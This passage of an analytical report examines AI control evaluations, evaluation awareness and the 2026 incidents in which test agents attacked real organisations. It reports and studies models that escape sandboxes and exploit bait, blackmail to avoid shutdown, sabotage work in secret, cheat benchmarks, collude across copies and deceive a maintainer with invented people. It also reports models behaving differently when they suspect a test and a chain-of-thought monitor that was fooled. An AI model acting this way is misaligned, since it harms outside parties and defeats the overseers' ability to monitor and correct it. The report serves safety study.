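P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose that both models tried to go out of scope in 40% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, their completion rates would still be 29.2% and 6.3%. The models would then have shown equal restraint, and the gap would come from Astra's greater skill. The completion rate is a reasonable measure of danger, but testers who want to measure restraint should also count failed attempts.

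OpenAI's classifiers might have stopped some of these attacks in the finished product. But AISI's result is still relevant to deciding how much to rely on those classifiers, because they have more to block if the model often oversteps without them.

### Two tests with opposite rankings

OpenAI's test of whether the same two models would go after out-of-scope targets gave nearly the opposite result, with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Astra. A reader who saw only this test would conclude that Astra was much better controlled, but would probably conclude the reverse from AISI's test alone.

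Astra's greater skill could explain why it completed more attacks than Sol in AISI's simulation, but not why its attempt rate was zero in one test and at least 29.2% in the other. The second rate is a minimum inferred from completed attacks, since each one required an attempt. Some other difference between the tests must be the cause, perhaps the model version, the instructions, the tasks or the targets. To find out which, testers could start from one setup and change these features one at a time, as O'Rahilly and Kaviani did with the tempting text.

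Whatever the cause, a rate of zero in one simulated deployment did not guarantee a low rate in another. This is strong evidence against giving a model a single score for restraint. A developer who compares a new model with the last one, as OpenAI did before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, therefore needs to test them in more than one environment.

### Whether a low rate carries over

Siren covers more environments than most tests, but its 1,700 scenarios are not 1,700 independent pieces of evidence. There are about 65 scenarios for each sandbox, and a model that leaves a sandbox once may be likely to leave it again. Statisticians allow for such clustering with this formula:

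effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of scenarios, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the results in a cluster are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. The 1,700 scenarios would carry about as much information as 400 independent ones if ρ were only 0.05, and as much as 26 if ρ were 1.

An average can also hide a high rate in one environment. A misaligned-use rate of 1% over 26 equally common sandboxes could mean 1% in each, or none in 25 of them and 26% in the other. A company that used that last kind of sandbox would have a serious problem despite the model's excellent overall score. Rates for each sandbox would help such a company more than the average does.

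Changing the kind of test can matter even more. Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* (2025) describes ASTRA (unrelated to OpenAI's model of the same name), a set of tests from the software company Intuit. The researchers tested 13 open models in ten simulated jobs, such as coding, managing printers and flying a delivery drone. Each job had its own rules, and the researchers used direct requests, long conversations and instructions hidden in tool output to try to get the agent to break them.

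The best models scored about 0.89 for keeping to the rules, and a few of the smallest scored below 0.40. Models that resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) were, if anything, slightly worse at keeping to their limits as agents. Scores on a separate test of rule-following in chat were only moderately related to the agents' scores. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may therefore not respect restrictions when it has tools.

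With only 13 models, the weak negative relationship may well be due to chance. For example, a measured correlation of −0.2 would have a 95% interval from about −0.68 to 0.39. Sheahan and Carroll's two rankings, by contrast, agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because both came largely from conversations.

Improvement on one test can also fail to carry over to other situations. Anthropic reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, but in its 2026 case studies models acted against their users' instructions in new ways, by altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. A developer therefore can't treat good behaviour in the old scenarios as evidence that the general problem has gone. The cases don't show how common these failures are, because the researchers were looking for them.

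There is some evidence that the behaviour in Siren also occurs where nobody has planted bait. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various mistakes in the sandbox configuration, though none of this compromised a system outside the sandbox. That agrees with Siren's finding that models often use an opening without doing serious harm, but Anthropic's review doesn't give the number of opportunities, so we can't compare the rates.

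O'Rahilly and Kaviani themselves warn that Siren's rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in real use. Every scenario contains a flaw and something worth taking, and most real tasks presumably don't. Suppose that one real task in 10,000 (an invented figure) resembled a Siren scenario, and that a model misused what it found in 1% of those. It would do so in one task in a million, or ten times a day in a system that handles ten million tasks a day. At Mythos 5's rate, it would do so 258 times a day.

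Even with a true figure, the calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a real sandbox as in one of Siren's. The recent models often suspected that they were in a test, in up to 67% of scenarios for Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic can't tell whether the suspicion made them more careful. If it did, the true rate in ordinary work would be higher than Siren's, and more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

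## Whether systems behave differently when they suspect a test

A model that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be in ordinary work, or less careful if it concludes that nothing it does can hurt anyone. Researchers call this suspicion "evaluation awareness" and have evidence of both effects. It is hard to say which is more common, partly because nobody has a good way to measure the suspicion.

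### Asking, reading and looking inside

The simplest way to check whether a model suspects a test is to show it the record of a task and ask whether the record comes from real use or a test. This measures whether the model can tell the two apart, but not whether it considered the possibility of a test while working. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that the question changes the model's input, so the answer describes a slightly different situation from the original.

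Answers also depend on who the model thinks will read them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in which its models got into real organisations' systems during tests. The researchers paused the record of one incident at many points and asked Claude Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't see.

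Testers can instead search the chain of thought for remarks about being in a test, usually with another model doing the reading. This picks up suspicion that arises without prompting but misses any that the model doesn't write down. AISI's results for two Anthropic models, which Donnelly and colleagues cite, show how far this method can diverge from asking:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
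|---|---|---|
| Recognised a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model was more than three times as likely to recognise a test when asked, even though its reasoning mentioned being tested about four-fifths less often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* notes that outside researchers often see only part of a model's reasoning, which is another reason to treat counts of such remarks as a lower bound.

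Researchers can also look for suspicion in the model's internal activity by fitting a simple formula, called a probe, to the numbers the model computes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They tried the probes on six open models. Given one real prompt and one test prompt, the best probe for each model identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the real prompts came from recorded chats and the test prompts from a standard set of questions, so the probes may have detected only the style of a benchmark.

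The probes' scores correlated only weakly, at most 0.19, with whether the models' replies hinted at a test. The rarity of such hints partly explains this. They appeared in at most about 6% of replies, so even a perfect probe could have reached a correlation of only about 0.41. But rarity does less to explain why a formula pointing in a random direction did better than the probe in four of the six models.

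To check a probe properly, researchers need to know when the model suspected a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a model that would let them know this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they think somebody is evaluating them. Further training removed both the sign and the suspicion from the model's reasoning but left the sign in its answers.

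On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers when the instructions didn't describe the task as an evaluation and in 94% when they did. The team then tried ten probes and two other kinds of tool on the model's internal activity, and none of them reliably predicted when the sign would appear. This may be partly because the sign isn't a consistent marker of when the model suspects a test. In scenarios about agents' misconduct, it appeared in under 1% of runs even when the instructions announced an evaluation, although the original model had remarked on an evaluation in 13.5% of them. Still, if these tools do poorly on a model built to show when it suspects a test, they are unlikely to be reliable on ordinary models.

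### How far realism removes suspicion

In ordinary chat, realism seems to remove most of the suspicion of being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic as tests, and 5.1% of the conversations replayed in Deployment Simulation. It labelled nearly all of some traditional tests as tests, including the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. OpenAI also searched the models' reasoning for remarks about alignment tests and for any thoughts about oversight, and again found similar rates in real and replayed traffic. The 5.4% is a baseline of false alarms, so a test with a rate near 5% is about as convincing as real traffic.

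Internal readings fit this pattern. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into sentences. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports that the tool found suspicion of being tested in 26% of problems from a version of SWE-bench and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real sessions. The suspicion never appeared in the visible reasoning. According to the blogger jeibros, it became less common when Anthropic reworded the tests to sound like a real user. Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up, so the gap between tests and real use is better evidence than any single figure.

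Tests of agents are harder to disguise. Clubic reports that in Siren, where the bait lies outside a weak sandbox, the four recent Claude models voiced suspicion of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, while the two earlier ones did so in 29% and 36%. Removing revealing details may not help much. AISI concluded from its experiment with OpenClaw that an agent can infer from an empty environment that it is being tested.

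Even a perfect simulation may arouse suspicion if the situation rarely comes up outside tests. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's tasks is a test, and that an impossible job with a password left where the model can find it occurs in one test in 100 but only one real task in a million. In a billion tasks, this situation would occur 10,000 times in tests and about 1,000 times in real use. A model that assumed it was being tested whenever it met this situation would be right about 91% of the time, however realistic the simulation. These figures are invented, but the same problem affects any temptation that testers present much more often than it arises in real use. Testers can reduce the problem by using more ordinary situations, but then they learn less about the rare ones that worry them most.

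### Suspicion and good behaviour in 2025

The studies that made evaluation awareness a prominent worry date from 2025 and tested models that their developers have since replaced. In one, Anthropic's original *Agentic Misalignment* study, models at invented companies could blackmail a user to avoid shutdown. The models blackmailed more often when their output described the scenario as real than when it described the scenario as a test.

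This is what we'd expect if suspecting a test made the model behave better, but it doesn't prove that suspicion was the cause. The comparison groups runs by whether the model said they were real, and whatever led it to say so, such as a slightly different reading of the emails, could also have made blackmail more likely.

Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 addressed that problem by altering the suspicion directly. The model voiced suspicion or called out the tester in about 13% of cases, and it "would generally behave unusually well" afterwards, according to the system card quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these patterns during the tests, the model mentioned tests much less and in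 some cases misbehaved more.

This is better evidence of cause and effect because the scenarios stayed the same. But a pattern that represents suspicious content may also help a model recognise fraud or a dangerous request, and suppressing it would weaken that ability too, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Even with the patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its awareness of tests could explain only part of its improvement over them.

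In a study of scheming the same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. Some of that rise might come from the model writing down more of its thoughts. Heidari and colleagues saw a smaller increase in an open model, Olmo3-32B, whose replies hinted at a test 0.9% of the time before its later stages of training and 6.1% after them. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers also edited models' reasoning, and Donnelly and colleagues note that adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often the models took covert actions.

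### Evidence from 2026 that points the other way

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that the model became more willing to help people misuse it, but that deception and power-seeking hardly changed. Other researchers have added or removed remarks about tests in the reasoning of open models and found small effects on behaviour at most. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between contexts.

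Some evidence suggests that AI systems can behave worse when they suspect a test. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's designers, says that other experiments at Anthropic had an unexpected result: Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real (*Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты*, 2026).

For one such setting, described in its September assessment, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, onto an imitation of the internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as a simulation, but in 24% of its harmful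 runs it treated the computers as real and the people on them as bots or actors.

This could mean that the exercise overstated the danger, since the models did severe harm only when they thought no real person would suffer. Anthropic is cautious about that interpretation because a model trying to finish an impossible task could be biased toward concluding that nothing is real. To test this, its researchers used the record of a real incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site while calling the internet a simulation. They went back to the point just before the model committed to this plan, added evidence that the system was real, and let the model continue.

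With the added evidence, the model said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before, so its talk of a simulation was probably more of an excuse than a reason. Its beliefs did have some effect, though. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the site was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

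Comparisons between models can also make suspicion look more important than it is. Lynch and colleagues put 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory, 20 times each, and gave them an experiment that they might object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that repeatedly sabotaged the work in secret, and it also voiced suspicion of a test most often, in 12 of its 20 runs. But it sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion (58%) and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not (50%). With so few runs, this difference is not evidence that suspicion affected its behavior.

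### How the findings could all hold

A model that suspects a test may believe at least two things: that somebody is assessing its conduct, which is a reason to be careful, and that the people and computers it is dealing with are imaginary, which removes a reason to be careful. A judge that searches the model's reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness may count both beliefs as evaluation awareness.

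Which meaning matters more probably depends on the scenario. A model that is given compromising emails and threatened with shutdown can easily guess that someone is testing whether it will resort to blackmail. Anthropic suspected that recognising the test simply reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. In a hacking exercise, the model is told that it is in an exercise and asked to attack something. It only has to guess whether a particular target is a fake one set up for the exercise, which it is allowed to attack.

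Both meanings may apply to the same kind of test. Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* that Anthropic thought models before Sonnet 4.5 might have recognised its fictional scenarios and merely "played along". If so, some of the older models' bad behaviour was closer to acting, and part of the newer model's apparent improvement came from treating the same scenarios as an examination. Differences in training could also matter, since a model trained to be careful about real consequences may be more likely to drop that care when it detects none.

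The direction of the effect determines the direction of the error. If a model suspects a test in a share s of runs,

measured failure rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

The last rate is the best guide to real use, where the model would rarely suspect a test. The measured rate is too low if suspicion makes a model careful, and too high if it makes the model careless.

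We can bound the error in Siren's results by assuming the worst case, in which a model misuses the bait only when it is unsuspicious. Sonnet 5.5 voiced suspicion in 67% of scenarios, and none of the recent models misused the bait in more than 1.6%. Sonnet 5.5's misuse rate in the remaining third of scenarios would then be at most about 4.8%, which is three times the published figure but still well below the rates for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.

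Voiced suspicion alone can't explain all of the improvement since Mythos 5, provided that the scenarios that aroused suspicion were otherwise like the rest. If Mythos 5, like Sonnet 5.5, had misused the bait only when it voiced no suspicion, raising its voiced suspicion to Sonnet 5.5's level would have cut its misuse rate from 25.8% to about 12% or 13%, whereas Sonnet 5.5's rate was below 2%.

Unvoiced suspicion could account for it. If Sonnet 5.5 had suspected a test in 95% of scenarios but said so in only 67%, the same worst case would allow a misuse rate of up to 32% in the other 5%. The reassurance therefore depends on how often the model suspects a test, and evidence from Donnelly and colleagues suggests that nobody can yet measure this reliably.

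### Why this matters more for control than for capability

An agent that breaks into a replica network has shown the ability to do so, whether or not it believed the network was real. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every SWE-Bench problem as a test, but its successful repairs still demonstrate its ability to fix programs. However, a model that suspects a test could fail on purpose, so its results could understate its ability.

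A claim about control, by contrast, concerns what a system will do when nobody is testing it, so suspicion of a test affects the behavior that testers want to measure. Testers can find out what a model can do by urging it on or training it on the task. Such efforts don't help in the same way with control, because misbehavior on instruction doesn't show what the model would do otherwise.

In its outside review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) named evaluation awareness as a possible weakness in the company's alignment assessment. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment, because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

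Publishing a test makes the problem worse, because later models may be trained on descriptions of it. For some of its recent work on reducing misconduct, Anthropic therefore used models whose initial training came before it published the blackmail scenario. Those models can't have recognised the scenario from the published account, but they could still have known roughly what such tests look like.

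### A comparison that would settle the matter

The most direct check is to compare the same model on the same tasks in a test and in use. OpenAI has come close to this for everyday faults by replaying GPT-5.4's own coding tasks with simulated tools. It reported that the rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of those in real use, so any difference was too small to show clearly. But the comparison covered all of the tasks, and few of them may have given the model a chance to break a limit.

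A developer could run a version for control in four steps:

1. After release, collect real tasks in which the model faced a stated limit and had a way past it, and record how often it broke the limit.
2. Rewind each task to just before that opportunity and let the same model continue in a simulated deployment.
3. Have the same people or graders judge both sets of outcomes without knowing which is which.
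4. In further replays, chosen at random, add clear signs either that the setting is a test or that it is real.

If the real rate matched the rate in the unaltered replays, the simulation was good enough for limits of that kind, whatever the model suspected. If the two differed, the replays with added signs would help to show whether the cause was suspicion or an inaccuracy in the simulation. Sorting runs by what the model said can't separate these explanations, because the model chooses what to say.

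The required sample sizes are manageable for common limits. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 2,300 opportunities in each set. If one real task in 10,000 offered such an opportunity, a system handling ten million tasks a day would encounter enough in a little over two days. Identifying them would be harder, because the developer's monitors would have to detect opportunities that the model passed up as well as those it took.

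For failures too serious to allow even once in real use, a developer would have only half of the comparison, the replays with added signs. The developer would also have to repeat the exercise for each new model, since suspicion seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 more careful, while Mythos 5 behaved worst in settings that it called fake.

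## What the 2026 test incidents show about carrying results over to the real world

In 2026, AI agents in several cyber tests attacked real organisations, which none of their testers had intended. These incidents are unusually direct evidence of what agents do when a simulated deployment is connected to the real world, although they were not designed as experiments and each happened under different conditions.

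### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking skills, partly with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models ran with reduced safeguards, behind controls intended to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Underhill's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

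In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. The outside investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents had found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept it.

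### Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, and a later search found a fourth, from January 2026. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, though the models still had their safety training.

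- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It did this in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms inspecting new software. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's database.
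- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated company, and stopped after recognising that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because models with alignment training had not clearly seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within its scope.

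In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

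Meta has also disclosed incidents involving its coding model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

### Why the rates can't be compared

Anthropic's first review found 6 affected runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's 10 in 122 is about 8%, some 1,900 times as high. Mythos 5 was involved in both, so better-behaved models are unlikely to be the main explanation. The two figures measure different things:

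| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | Those that might have had internet access | All of them, and all had internet access |
| Instructions | The surroundings are simulated and have no internet | No ban on using the internet against outsiders |
| What made a run count as affected | Getting into a real organisation's systems | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet, even a failed one |
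| Affected runs | 6 of 141,006 | 10 of 122 |

The opportunity to reach outsiders probably matters most. If only 73 of Anthropic's runs had offered one, its rate would also have been about 8%. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no further case as severe. Dividing its seven affected runs by that total gives about 1 in 69 million. This lower rate doesn't mean the models are safer, because the calculation only adds runs in which little could go wrong.

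The difference in what each figure counts has the same effect. If AISI had counted only successful break-ins, its rate might have been close to zero. Neither figure is a control failure rate, because nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and a statement that there is no internet access is not an instruction to stay off the internet.

AISI's runs allow a fairer comparison between models, since all seven had the same access. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), in 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and in none of the other five models' 44. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site and later agents used them. If they had been independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. OpenAI's agents were even less independent. About 58% of them joined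 the attack, but they were in contact with each other, so this is closer to one event than to 700.

### Whether the measured capability was real

The incidents confirm that hacking skills like those in the tests work on real targets. Anthropic's models got into real organisations with basic techniques, and the two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Some real networks seem to be as poorly monitored as The Last Ones.

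However, this doesn't give us a success rate. A test on a replica measures the chance of breaking into a particular target, but an agent on the internet can look for the weakest. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company. If one organisation in 1,000 were weak enough for an agent to break into, an agent that attacked a single organisation at random would almost always fail, but an agent that examined 9,000 would have a better than 99.9% chance of finding at least one it could enter. Failure against a well-built replica is therefore little reassurance about an agent that can choose its targets.

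The attacks were less successful where people or automated systems were watching for them. The library where Mythos 5 had uploaded its package automatically removed it within about an hour, and a human reviewer stopped the attack on the open-source project. AISI warns that in several cases the attacks were only narrowly stopped, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

A benchmark score can also be misleading about a dangerous model. An agent with a universal cheat for ExploitGym could score highly without solving the tasks, so its score would be weak evidence of its skill at them. But to use the cheat, the agents broke into two companies' systems and coordinated the work among hundreds of copies, and a score for solving set tasks wouldn't measure either ability. Cheating seems to be common, since AISI reported in July that it had found some in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

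### Whether the instructions caused the failures

In July Anthropic said that the models attacked real systems because they had been told everything was simulated. This was plausible, since test designers fill cyber ranges with realistic details, and a realistic target is not in itself a sign that the exercise has gone wrong.

Later experiments on the internal research model support the explanation up to a point. Anthropic went back to the moment when the model had recognised a real company's name, inserted a statement into its reasoning and let it continue for up to ten turns:

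| Statement inserted | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| The surroundings are real | 100% |
| A neutral statement | 14% |
| None | 5.5% |
| The surroundings are simulated | 0% |

So a belief that nothing is real can keep an attack going. The 5.5% is also a reason to be cautious about single runs. In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, its most recent, had stopped by itself, but the replays suggest that it might easily have carried on.

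Opus 4.7's attack seems to have had more to do with a mistake about what it was allowed to do than with a mistake about what was real. The model correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but attacked because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to excuse. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems in only three places, about 1% of its actions. Adding such evidence in replays hardly changed what the model did. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning and says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on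 their statements.

AISI's agents overstepped even though AISI had meant them to have internet access, so agents can overstep without being falsely told they have none. Such a statement may still make overstepping more likely. Anthropic's replays can't show how much it contributed, because they start partway through, when the model is already committed to a course of action. To find out, testers could run the whole exercise many times in a sealed copy of the test environment and change only that statement.

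Anthropic thinks that clear instructions about scope would probably have prevented the incidents, but its own replays give some reason for caution. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule stated at the beginning could have had much less effect by the end. On the other hand, the model would have read that rule before it had any plan to defend, and stated rules did greatly reduce escapes in Siren.

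Letting a model end a task may help as much as giving it a rule. Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that began when the model discovered its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time.

### What tests without safeguards say about released systems

Several safeguards on released products would probably have stopped these attacks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and that the filter in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

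The test incidents therefore don't show how often a customer's agent will attack strangers. AISI likewise says that its configurations were not available to the public. The companies did these checks themselves, on incidents they already knew about, and three cases are too few to show that the safeguards are reliable. But the claim is believable, because safeguards of this kind are meant to stop such attacks.

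More worryingly, Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read the chain of thought for sabotage and recklessness, caught the other incidents but would have missed the one with Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was in danger. The model's restraint and the monitor would have failed for the same reason, so a safety case could not treat them as independent safeguards.

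People also use these models outside the released product. OpenAI's internal research model was never going to have customers, but it still did real damage. AISI warns that capable agents could take unintended action in internal research or with privileged access, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test without safeguards may resemble an AI company's own research environment fairly well, even if it is a poor imitation of a public chatbot.

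### Faulty tests or a lack of restraint

Ross McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, described the Hugging Face attack as more about containment than about an attacker, and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. He has a good case. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled what its agents did. The agents were also pursuing their assigned tasks. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack on the company said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

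OpenAI, however, concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop (2026). The behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. AISI's results also count against an explanation based only on the test. Its agents had the same internet access in all 122 runs and overstepped in 10. In some of those 10, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic thought in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure, but by September it described them as cases of misalignment.

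The faulty set-up explains how the attacks could reach strangers, but not why Opus 4.7 kept going once it knew the company was real. Real workplaces also have open connections and badly written instructions, so its decision to continue matters for judging whether an agent is controllable. But an impossible task with no stated scope and no way to give up probably tests a model's restraint much more than most ordinary work does, so we should expect this failure less often in ordinary work.

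Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope, and Anthropic has since added one. It also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in training and found no single cause. METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances (The Decoder summarises its proposals). Without those answers, Anthropic's new test may detect only the same failure again.

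### Safer tests and less realistic ones

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. By the end of August it had introduced closer monitoring, hardened its training and testing environments, and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed their design. AISI then resumed most of its testing. Its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default.

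These changes can make a test more or less like deployment, depending on whose deployment it imitates. A criminal with an unrestricted model has the whole internet and nobody watching, so a sealed and monitored range is a less realistic test of that use. But a careful company gives its agent limited permissions, tells it what is in scope and monitors its work, so most of the changes make a test of that company's agent more realistic.

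When isolation makes a test less realistic, the loss matters less for testing capability than for testing control. If an agent needs the internet mainly to download tools, testers can put copies of those tools inside the range. They can then estimate the effect of isolation by comparing the agent's scores with those of an agent allowed to download from a short list of sites. AISI hopes that fine-grained network controls will preserve the realism its tests need.

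Completely isolating a model during a test of control removes its opportunity to misbehave. Testers can give it an imitation internet instead, as Anthropic did when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident, but then a model that says its surroundings are fake is right. If developers use many such imitations in training, the model also has good reason to assume that the next internet it encounters is fake. Mythos 5 made that mistake with the real internet. A rule about which systems are in scope avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the systems are real.

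Isolation can also fail. A rough estimate of the consequences is

expected affected runs = number of runs × P(a way out is open) × P(the agent oversteps | a way out is open)

In AISI's test the way out was always open, and 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, were affected. If isolation had failed in only one run in 1,000, the expected number of affected runs would have been about 0.01. With the same isolation and the same 8% rate, the expected number for a programme of 141,006 runs would be about 12, so a large programme needs much better isolation than a small one. The chance of a way out also depends on the model, since OpenAI's agents made their own. Some precautions don't make a test less realistic. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, and an agent would have no reason to notice such a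 check.
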